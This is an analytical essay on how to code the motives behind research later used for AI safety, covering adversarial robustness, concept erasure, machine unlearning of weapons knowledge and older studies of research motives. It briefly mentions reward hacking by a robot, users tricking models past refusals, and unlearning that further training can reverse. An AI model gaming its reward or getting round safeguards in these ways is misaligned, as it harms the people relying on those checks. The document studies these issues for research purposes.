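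(1 − p) × ordinary error + p × error under attack

One published defence was worse than no defence unless attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Few security papers argued that such attackers were common enough to justify a defence. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system and analysed the threats to it.

They also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under the standard rules. When they altered only the background, leaving every digit readable, the defence failed completely.

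### What a mismatch says about motive

A poor match between motive and method has innocent explanations, and Gilmer and colleagues do not accuse anyone of insincerity. Some researchers may have cared about security but known little about it, which is plausible because most of this literature had developed without close links to the older research on spam and malware. Others may have chosen the topic for another reason and mentioned security because earlier papers did. Gilmer and colleagues think so many papers followed partly because the standard rules gave everyone a number to improve.

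A coder should give a stated security motive less weight if the paper never describes a plausible attacker. This doesn't show what the real motive was, and it is weak evidence about the authors' sincerity unless they could reasonably have been expected to know what attackers do.

The same check would be too harsh on researchers who worry about TAI. They can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so they may study handwritten digits, which are much further from a catastrophe than an altered stop sign is from a car crash. Goodfellow and colleagues had simplified their problem in a similar way. According to the 2018 paper, they meant small changes to be a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that the solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this is partly his own account, written four years later. The best solutions have apparently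 not carried over, but that isn't evidence that the hope was insincere.

Different people have also read different motives into the same paper. Gilmer and colleagues include *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in the literature that treats robustness to small changes as a security problem. Riedel and Deibel later listed it as TAI safety research. Both could be right, since authors may tailor the reasons they give to their readers.

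### Worst-case tests without an attacker

In a footnote, Goodfellow replied to the main criticism by arguing that research on small changes is useful basic science if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and that it may later matter for security. On this view, the attacker in the standard rules is a way to find errors, and it doesn't matter whether any criminal would behave that way.

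Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got 51% right. It got none right on digits with much smaller adversarial changes. Random testing would have missed these failures almost entirely. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

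Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that errors found by an optimisation procedure are still worth removing, and suggest presenting such defences as contributions to machine learning instead of security. But their objection about measurement applies to science too. A worst-case test is informative only if the search comes close to the worst case, and later researchers showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported. Proofs like those of Wong and Kolter avoid this difficulty, although they do not cover changes outside the limit.

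Reward hacking doesn't justify the standard rules in the defence papers, under which an attacker starts from a random photograph and keeps its changes invisible. Those papers lacked a realistic attacker, and a capable AI system could search for errors far more thoroughly than a thief, but a robot trained to get a high tidiness score would have no reason to follow either rule.

If a coder accepts Goodfellow's reply, many defence papers should move from "security" to "science". There would then be more science papers that could turn out to have unforeseen benefits. But his footnote explains how basic research might later help security, which is already a rough impact story. A lenient reviewer would have accepted it, so a later benefit to security would be weak evidence against asking for such stories.

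### Where safety ends and security begins

Researchers still disagree about whether attacks on AI systems belong to safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose that AI safety is about unintended harm and AI security is about deliberate attacks. They compare the distinction to protecting a message. A checksum reveals whether noise on the line has corrupted the message, but an enemy who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so protecting against an enemy requires cryptography and a secret key.

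Under this rule, natural changes in a system's surroundings are a safety problem, while inputs crafted to cause misclassification are a security problem. *Security-First AI* (2025) similarly classes protection from external attacks and internal corruption as security, and a wide range of other concerns, from transparency to existential risk, as safety.

The rule classifies a failure by the intent of whoever causes it, so it does not show why a researcher studied the failure. It can also put the same weakness in both categories. An image that fools a neural network is a security problem if a thief finds it, but Lin and colleagues would presumably call it a safety problem if a robot found it while seeking reward, because they count misaligned objectives as a safety problem. The same defence might work in both cases, and its inventor may have had either or neither in mind.

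Lin and colleagues present their definitions as a proposal because people use the terms less consistently in practice. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, observe that researchers have mostly studied the central safety problems in settings without an attacker. They discuss some safety problems together with security, however, because those problems involve an attacker. The 2026 conference dataset goes further and lists adversarial robustness as a branch of safety.

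Governments have also changed where they draw the line between safety and security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" here largely means protecting the public from people who misuse AI. Amodei and colleagues had called that "abuse" and reserved "security" for attacks on a legitimate AI system.

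The institute has continued to work on alignment under its new name. A coder who inferred motive from employers' names would record a change in February 2025 for researchers who may have continued the same projects for the same reasons.

### Whether to count security work as safety work

The best argument for counting security research as safety research is that both protect people when a system fails. A passenger in a self-driving car is in equal danger whether snow or a vandal causes the car to misread a sign. Lin and colleagues point out that a security failure can become a safety failure, since someone who hijacks a car can crash it. A coder who excluded a researcher worried about vandals would have to explain why the source of the danger matters more than the researcher's wish to prevent it.

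That argument is weaker for spam filters. Safety-motivated research aims to reduce harm from AI systems, but spam is a harm that people cause, and a filter that misses it only fails to prevent that harm. If research on every tool for stopping crime counted, a study of burglar alarms that use machine learning would be AI safety research.

People who separate security from safety also point to the difference in adversaries. Spammers want to make money and stop when an attack costs more than it earns. Many TAI safety researchers worry about a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, and a defence that works by making attacks unprofitable may do nothing against such a system. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a security method will transfer to safety, but it is weaker evidence about motive, since a researcher can want to prevent both kinds of harm.

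Different funders are even weaker evidence, since sorting by funder would separate Wong and Kolter from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who worked on the same problem. The remaining objection is that security research would have happened anyway. Companies would have paid for spam filtering even if nobody had ever worried about AI. But whether the work would have happened anyway is a separate question from why the researchers did it, as the dispute over listing verification papers showed.

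A historian would do better to record security as its own category, and then note whether the researchers feared harm from the AI system itself or from criminals it was meant to stop. Research on protecting self-driving cars from altered signs would count as safety-motivated under a rule that includes near-term harm, provided the historian believes the stated motive. The early spam papers would not count, and Biggio and colleagues' work on PDF malware probably would not either, because the harm they addressed came from criminals. Szegedy and colleagues' paper and the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues would not count in any case, because both teams gave scientific reasons for their work.

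## Fairness and privacy methods that safety researchers later used

Researchers who study fairness and privacy mostly worry about harm from computer systems and the organizations that run them, whereas spam researchers wanted to stop criminals. For example, a search engine might rank women's pages below men's, or a medical model might reveal a patient's genes. Preventing these harms counts as safety research if AI safety is defined broadly. If the definition covers only catastrophes and loss of control, anything that TAI safety researchers borrow from fairness or privacy research is an unforeseen benefit.

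Safety researchers have taken an interest in two methods from these fields. Concept erasure removes information about something, such as a person's gender, from a model's internal representations. Machine unlearning removes part of what a trained model has learned.

### A gender direction in word embeddings

Concept erasure grew out of work on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which act as its position in space. Software learns these positions from large collections of text, and words with similar meanings end up close together. The differences between positions also reflect meaning, so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as from "king" to "queen".

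Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used the same arithmetic to find the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They used a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles. Ten crowdworkers judged each of 150 analogies it produced for "she" and "he", and for 29 of the analogies, at least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype.

Their stated motive is to prevent discrimination. They imagine a search engine that uses the embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, John's would rank higher, because the embedding puts computing terms closer to male names.

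To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one position from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not identical, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation in them. They then removed that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and left it in words like "grandmother". The main step is

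w′ = w − (w · g) g

where w is the word's position and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. To get w · g, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results. It measures how far the word lies along the gender direction.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose "he" is at (1, 1) and "she" is at (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so g = (0.6, 0.8). If "nurse" is at (2, 1), its gender component is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2g, or (1.2, 1.6), moves "nurse" to (0.8, −0.6), where its gender component is zero. If "surgeon" is at (0.2, −1.4), its gender component is −1, and removing it also moves "surgeon" to (0.8, −0.6).

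This operation is a projection because it moves every point onto the line at right angles to g. "Nurse" and "surgeon" land on the same spot only because a single dimension is left to represent the rest of their meaning. The real embedding would have 299 dimensions left, so the words would stay distinct.

### From repeated projection to concept erasure

Removing one direction mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore used the data to find which directions to remove. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it relied on, and repeated this on what was left. The space that remains after each projection is the classifier's null space, so they named the method iterative null-space projection.

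At first, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which is not limited to straight boundaries, still classified 85% of the words correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues mention several uses for removing information, but they tested the method on bias and fairness, with examples such as hiring and loan decisions. They also describe earlier work that used null spaces to protect privacy in classifiers, so fairness and privacy research already used some of the same mathematics.

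The thirty-five rounds may have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection, based on the average positions of the two groups, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other words less. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier trained in any of the usual ways can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average position.

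They also found the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part and changes the rest as little as possible.

Making the groups' averages equal does not remove all information about gender. Suppose women's data points lie at −2 and 2 on a line, and men's at −1 and 1. Both averages are zero, but the groups can still be told apart by their distance from zero. Averages can also be equal over a whole dataset but differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses.

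Belrose and colleagues give fairness and interpretability as the reasons for their work. In their fairness experiment, they erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from these representations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap between its success rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

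In interpretability work, safety researchers erased a concept from a model to test whether the model relied on it. Removing information about parts of speech from every layer of one language model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

The paper does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. But two of its authors worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that also does alignment research, so a coder who went by affiliation might mark it as safety research. One who went by the earlier paper of Ravfogel, another co-author, would mark it as fairness research.

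### From deleting records to removing dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning also began with harms to ordinary users. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) starts with privacy. Researchers had shown that a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin could leak patients' genetic markers, and Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014 after Europe's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten". Deleting a record from a database is not enough to protect privacy if a model trained on that record still reflects it.

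Cao and Yang give two more reasons for making systems forget data. Attackers can plant false examples in a security system's training data, and the system must then forget those examples. Stray data also makes recommendations worse. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept seeing news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. Cao and Yang add that forgetting would benefit companies, since customers would share more data and the legal risks would fall.

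Retraining a model without a record removes that record's influence, but it can be slow. Cao and Yang instead rewrote learning algorithms to compute the model from only a few sums over the data. Suppose a shop's model uses the average of 1,000 purchases, which total £50,000. If a customer asks the shop to delete a £500 purchase, the shop can subtract £500 from the total and 1 from the count, without looking at the other 999 purchases. The average falls from £50 to £49.55. For one malware detector, this method cut the time needed to remove the influence of a planted example from over a day to less than a second.

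The paper won a Test of Time award at the IEEE security and privacy conference in 2025, according to Columbia University. By then, safety researchers had taken up unlearning for a different purpose. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop language models from helping people make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Many of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that unlearning first became popular as a response to privacy concerns.

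Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often trick a model into answering. Tricking it achieves little if the model no longer has the dangerous knowledge. To test for that knowledge, Li and colleagues commissioned experts to write multiple-choice questions on topics that are close to the most dangerous information but not sensitive themselves. The set originally had 4,157 questions.

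Their method changes the model's internal activity on dangerous texts and holds it steady on harmless ones. In the original version, they compared the model's activity when told that it was a novice in a subject with its activity when told that it was an expert. The difference v points from expert to novice. They then trained the model to minimize

‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c v)‖² + α ‖h′(y) − h(y)‖²

where h is the original model's activity, h′ is the edited model's, x is a dangerous text and y a harmless one. The number c sets how far to push towards the novice, and α how strongly to protect everything else.

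The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The models kept most of their general knowledge, but they also lost harmless knowledge of virology and computer security. Three existing unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, and the best of them still left it scoring 45.2% in biology. Li and colleagues took the goal of making a model forget from privacy research, but they needed a new method. Most earlier methods erased particular records or facts, whereas this work required removing a whole subject without a complete list of what it contained.

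Concept erasure has had less direct use in safety. Li and colleagues cite Belrose and colleagues for showing how to erase a concept such as gender, but note that nobody had shown that such methods could remove dangerous scientific knowledge. The vector v that Li and colleagues use resembles the gender direction, since both come from subtracting one half of a contrasting pair from the other. But they credit later work on steering language models for v, and subtraction is too basic for the resemblance to be evidence of borrowing.

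*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) combines the two lines of research more clearly. It describes an unlearning method based on null-space projection and tests it on Li and colleagues' questions. On two models, the method removed more of the dangerous knowledge than a revised version of Li and colleagues' method did, and preserved slightly more general knowledge. Many researchers still use concept erasure for its original purpose. For example, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) uses LEACE as its main way to erase sensitive attributes.

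### Doubts about unlearning for safety

Whether unlearning makes AI safer is not settled. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is much better suited to removing data than to controlling abilities, and call privacy and legal compliance its "most viable application". A person's record is a definite thing to remove, whereas the ability to make a weapon comes from many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, and a model may be able to work out a removed piece from the others.

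They also point out that the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. Removing a model's knowledge of how security flaws work may cause it to miss them in the code it writes. The removal is often shallow, so a little further training, even on harmless and unrelated text, can restore the knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested whether editing the model had removed the knowledge. An automated attack that succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the edited model after 2,500 steps, but they tried it on just one question from each of two subjects. Linear probes trained on the edited model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neural network recovered gender with 85% accuracy from embeddings from which Ravfogel and colleagues' linear classifier could not.

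A historian who counts unlearning as a benefit to safety research should therefore record whether safety researchers only tried it or also benefited from it. Li and colleagues clearly tried it, but the objections cast doubt on how much it helped, particularly for models that users can download and retrain.

### The broad and narrow views

On the broad view, Bolukbasi and colleagues were doing AI safety research because they wanted to stop an AI system from harming women. They describe the spread of bias as a "danger". Cao and Yang would also qualify, at least for wanting to stop models from exposing people's secrets. Barez and colleagues, who mostly write about catastrophic misuse, call the removal of personal data an essential aspect of AI safety. ETO's rule would treat the two lines of research differently, since it covers undesired bias but leaves out most privacy work.

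Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend the broad view. They worry that tying safety to existential risk excludes people who approach safety differently, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

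To support this, they reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023. They searched two large databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term related to designing, training, running or retiring a system. They also followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, had no lessons beyond one narrow application, or did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation.

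They then recorded the risks that each paper addressed, and a paper could have more than one.

| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring, including models nobody can interpret | 72 |
| Misspecified systems, including some privacy violations | 66 |
| Lack of control, including misaligned goals | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration by learning agents | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
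| Changing conditions | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, including theories about superintelligent AI | 20 |

The review is good evidence that many researchers who write about safe AI are not writing about extinction. It is weaker evidence for how "safety" should be used, because the search terms influenced the result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if a few bad data points don't upset it, which probably helps explain why noise and outliers come first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out the online forums where many people discuss existential risk, and they warn readers about this.

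Their search would probably have missed the work that founded both lines of research. It required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and no such word appears in the titles or abstracts of the papers by Bolukbasi, Ravfogel, Belrose, and Cao and Yang. Yet they list a later paper on efficient unlearning as a prominent contribution to safety. A coder who followed their search would leave out the original papers and include later ones that built on them, although all of these papers could have had the same motive.

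The case for the narrow view is that it lets us see when research done for other reasons unexpectedly helped safety. If every attempt to prevent harm counts as safety research, fairness and privacy research counts from the start, even where the researchers never thought about catastrophe. Some fairness researchers might also reject the label, since critics in their field argue that worry about speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI harms now.

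I think the broad view better describes the authors' motives, but it doesn't mean they foresaw the later uses. Cao and Yang may have cared about safety in the broad sense without ever imagining a chatbot that could advise a terrorist. A historian can code their paper as safety-motivated and its later use to remove weapons knowledge from models as unforeseen, if the record has a separate column for each.

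### How separate the two communities are

If safety and fairness researchers rarely work together, fairness researchers are less likely to have had TAI in mind. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. In their keyword lists, debiasing and data privacy fall under ethics, and interpretability falls under safety.

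A paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed. The abstract of *LEACE* contains "interpretability" from the safety list and "gender bias" from the ethics list, so it would score 0.5 and count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They describe the link between the fields as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than a split between the fields.

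Other figures in the study also suggest a partial separation. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to borrowing, since Li and colleagues could take up unlearning without writing a paper with Cao or Yang. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) comes closer to measuring borrowing by examining how papers in each field refer to the other. It classes 95.4% of roughly 3,500 papers as disengaged from the other field, and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to safety. Of the ethics papers that do, 5.5% attack the safety field outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics.

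These studies make it more plausible that a typical fairness paper had nothing to do with TAI, but they can't establish the motive behind any particular paper. Roytburg and Miller's data also begins in 2020, after Bolukbasi et al. and Cao and Yang published their papers.

### Coding the distance between aim and use

A coder could record how much a method's later use differed from its original aim, instead of choosing between the broad and narrow views. One way is to ask whether the aim and the use concern the same kind of harm, and whether the method removes the same kind of thing in both. A paper can have several aims, so the coder would answer these questions for each pair of aim and use.

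| Original aim | Later use | Same kind of harm? | Same kind of target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Yang: forget examples that an attacker planted | Removing the effects of poisoned data from language models, which Barez and colleagues think unlearning can help with | Yes | Yes |
| Cao and Yang: forget a person's data | Removing knowledge useful for weapons, by Li and colleagues | No | No, a whole subject instead of known records |
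| Ravfogel and colleagues: hide gender from classifiers | Removing knowledge useful for weapons, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | No | Arguably, since both remove something spread across many examples |

This records more than a yes-or-no code would, and people who disagree about what "safety" means could still agree on most of the entries. Its weakness is that distance depends on how the coder describes the work. For example, Cao and Yang and Li and colleagues all wanted a trained model to stop using something it had learned, so a coder who describes their work that way would record the same aim for both.

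Hindsight makes the problem worse, because once someone has used a method for deleting customers' data to remove a model's knowledge of viruses, the new use looks obvious. Coders could guard against this by listing the uses they would expect from the original paper before they read any later work. For Cao and Yang's paper, the list would include preventing leaks of medical data, repairing poisoned malware detectors and stopping unwanted news about a quiz show, but probably not removing knowledge of biological weapons.

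## How earlier studies of science coded motive

Governments were debating the unforeseen benefits of research decades before AI safety researchers were. They wanted to know whether useful inventions come mainly from people working on practical problems or from people who only want to understand something, because the answer affected budgets for basic research. From the 1960s, several teams traced inventions back to the research behind them and sorted that research by its purpose. They reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they used different counting methods.

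### Project Hindsight

By 1963 the US Department of Defense was spending about $1.5 billion a year on research and wanted to know what it was getting for the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how it tried to find out. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft, and looked in each for technology that the previous system had lacked. They asked the designers where that technology came from, then questioned the people the designers named, and continued until they reached whoever had the original idea.

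The teams counted "events", each of which began with a new idea and ended when someone first showed that it worked. They documented 710, about 9% in science and 91% in technology. Raymond Isenson, the colonel who directed the project, estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

In a 1967 summary for the journal *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, meaning research not motivated by a practical problem. The final report gives 0.2%, but either figure amounts to one or two events.

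Isenson distinguished undirected from directed research by how a project begins and ends. An undirected project starts when a scientist observes something and ends with a report to other scientists, while a directed project starts with the statement of a problem and ends with a report to whoever posed it. The experiments in between could be the same. Isenson called these definitions arbitrary and said they described only the two ends of a spectrum.

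To judge motive, the teams considered only what had led directly to the new idea. They ignored why the researcher was doing that kind of work, whether the researcher had chosen it freely, and personal drives. A physicist who had studied semiconductors for years out of fascination would therefore count as directed if an engineer's question prompted the idea.

Sometimes the classification depended on the employer. The project included eight events in the history of the transistor, all at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Isenson classed them as directed research because Bell was "obviously applications oriented". That describes the company's reasons for paying for the work, but the physicists may have had others.

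The teams also relied on people's memories of work up to 20 years old. Isenson found that researchers often had trouble tracing their own motives, so he thought 2% to 3% of the events could move between two of the technology categories. Such an error would be about ten times as large as the whole undirected category.

Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, which gives some idea of how repeatable the method was. One team examined almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the events on the other team's list. If the shorter list had 100 events, the two lists would have shared 90 out of a combined total of about 150. Isenson reported that the teams got much the same breakdown by funder, cost and type of laboratory, but did not say whether they agreed about motive.

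### TRACES

These results worried the National Science Foundation, which pays for research that has no practical mission. It commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published in 1968. The researchers traced five innovations: the birth control pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, which traps reactive molecules in a frozen gas so chemists can study them.

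TRACES defined non-mission research as the search for knowledge without special regard for its application. About 70% of the key events were non-mission research. According to the National Science Foundation, all five innovations originated in such research.

Each sponsor got a result that favoured the kind of research it paid for. The Defense Department's study found that the department's programmes had financed more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the foundation's study found that innovation begins with the kind of work the foundation supports. Neither sponsor had to falsify anything, because three choices in the design of the studies made their results differ.

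One difference between Hindsight and TRACES was the period they covered. Hindsight counted nothing from before 1945, whereas TRACES went back to the 1850s. Engineers began developing the Bullpup missile in 1954, so Hindsight could credit earlier research for the missile's original design only if it dated from the previous nine years. In the TRACES cases, non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which for Bullpup would have been between 1924 and 1934.

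The cut-off also affected the two kinds of research unequally. Isenson found that directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

A longer period isn't automatically fairer, though. Nobody can work on improving a device before someone has thought of it, so the share of research without a mission tends to rise the further back a historian looks. Tracing the research back as far as Newton gives a good reason to value existing scientific knowledge, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on adding to it now.

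The studies also counted different things. A Hindsight event could be a small improvement to a manufacturing process, and it counted for as much as the transistor. TRACES counted events that its researchers considered key. Suppose a radio depends on one discovery from undirected physics research, four important inventions and 95 minor improvements. Undirected research accounts for 1% of the events if a historian counts them all, and 20% if he or she leaves out the minor improvements.

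Isenson admitted that equal weights made sense only within a single weapon system, and that basic research had been very valuable in the few places where the teams found it. Much of its influence could not appear as an event, because engineers learned physics from courses, textbooks and handbooks, and many of the books they consulted most were at least 15 years old. Isenson wrote that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

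The last choice was which work to call undirected. Counting the eight transistor events as undirected would raise the undirected share from 0.2% to a little over 1%, and counting every scientific event would raise it to 9%. Adding all the work on general-purpose technology, such as rocket propellants and structural materials, would bring the total to 36%, still only about half the TRACES figure. The period, the unit, and the difference between weapons and civilian products must therefore account for much of the gap.

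Isenson warned that Hindsight did not support any valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. Sherwin and Isenson had also said that their results did not call into question the value of such research over 50 years or more.

### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, applied the same approach to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked specialists to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung diseases. With the help of consultants, they then identified 529 key articles that had made those advances possible.

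They judged motive from the text of each article. An article was clinically oriented if its authors mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, or in explaining its symptoms. Experiments on animals or single cells could qualify. 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented. Because one sentence about patients was enough to qualify, the rule is unlikely to have exaggerated how many articles mentioned no clinical interest.

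Comroe and Dripps separately classified 62% of the articles as basic research, which they defined as work to find the mechanism behind an effect. An article could be both basic and clinically oriented. For example, a doctor who investigates why a patient's blood clots too easily is looking for a mechanism and wants to treat a disease. At least 21% of the articles must have been both, even if every article without a clinical aim was basic.

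People who wanted more money for laboratory science usually quoted the 62%, and Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that it was widely taken as justification for such funding. But only the 41% measures the authors' stated purpose, since the 62% measures what the research was about.

The study remained in use for decades. In 2010, Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, defended it against a critic in *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"*.

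### Attempts to repeat the study

In 1987 Richard Smith, a medical editor, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason responded with *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), partly because British research councils' spending on basic research had risen from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, and its share of civil research and development from 42% to 61%. They did not think Comroe and Dripps's study had directly caused the change, but people often cited it to support the change.

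Grant and colleagues tried to apply Comroe and Dripps's method to intensive care for newborn babies and concluded that the original study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then designed a new method, in which they surveyed experts to identify five of the most important advances in the field and used bibliographic databases to find and classify the articles behind them. After a lag of about 17 years, only 2% to 21% of this research was basic.

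Several things could explain the drop from 62%. Intensive care for babies may depend less on laboratory science than heart surgery does. Citation searches can also miss old discoveries that doctors no longer cite. And bibliometric studies often classify an article by the journal that published it, so an investigation of how a premature baby's lungs fail would probably count as clinical if it appeared in a journal for paediatricians, although Comroe and Dripps would have called it basic. Grant and colleagues warned readers not to rely too heavily on their figures, because the new method had significant limitations.

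The comparison also can't confirm or refute the 41% figure, because Grant and colleagues measured how basic the research was, not how many authors had patients in mind.

| Study | Where the researchers started | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems, with research since 1945 | Events with no practical problem behind them | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| TRACES | Five civilian innovations, with research since the 1850s | Key events in research without a mission | About 70% |
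| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | Key articles that mention no clinical interest | 41% |
| Comroe and Dripps | The same ten advances | Key articles that look for a mechanism | 62% |
| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in newborn intensive care | Articles that databases identify as basic | 2% to 21% |

All these researchers started from a success and worked backwards. Project Retrosight, by RAND Europe and Brunel University, instead started from grants for research on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and followed them forwards. SSTI reported that basic research had more influence on other academics over 15 to 20 years, while clinical research had more effect on society. Working forwards lets researchers include projects that led nowhere, so it is better for comparing two kinds of funding. It can still miss benefits that take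 longer than 20 years to appear.

### Definitions by purpose

Governments also have to classify research by its purpose when they report their research spending. They follow the *Frascati Manual*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The manual defines basic research as work done primarily to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, without any particular application in view. Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but primarily for a specific practical aim.

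The manual's definition of basic research depends on the purpose of the work, whereas Comroe and Dripps's depended on what the researchers investigated. A study of how blood clots that aims at a particular treatment is therefore basic research under their definition but applied research under the manual's. Statisticians who compare "basic research" across studies can easily end up comparing different kinds of work.

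The manual's definition works badly for people who want both knowledge and a use for it. Some of them fit its subcategory of oriented basic research, which covers work that people expect to help with recognised or future problems. Bell's semiconductor research probably belongs there, although Hindsight recorded it simply as directed.

The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that the search for understanding and the concern for use are separate goals, and that a researcher can have either, both or neither. A coder should therefore ask about each goal separately.

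| | Not concerned with use | Concerned with use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr, working out the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur, studying microbes in order to prevent disease and spoilage |
| **Does not seek it** | Careful observation of particular things, as in a guide to birds | Thomas Edison, developing electric lighting |

Pasteur cared a great deal about both basic understanding and practical use, but on a single scale from basic to applied he would have to go in the middle, as if he had cared only moderately about each. The articles that Comroe and Dripps classed as both basic and clinically oriented combine the two goals in much the same way. So does Chris Olah's interpretability research from about 2018, since he wanted to understand neural networks for their own sake and to make them safer.

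Using two scales keeps a coder from treating proof of curiosity as proof that the researcher had no practical aim. The coder still has to decide whether to believe what an author wrote, and whether the "concern for use" at Bell was the company's or the physicists'.
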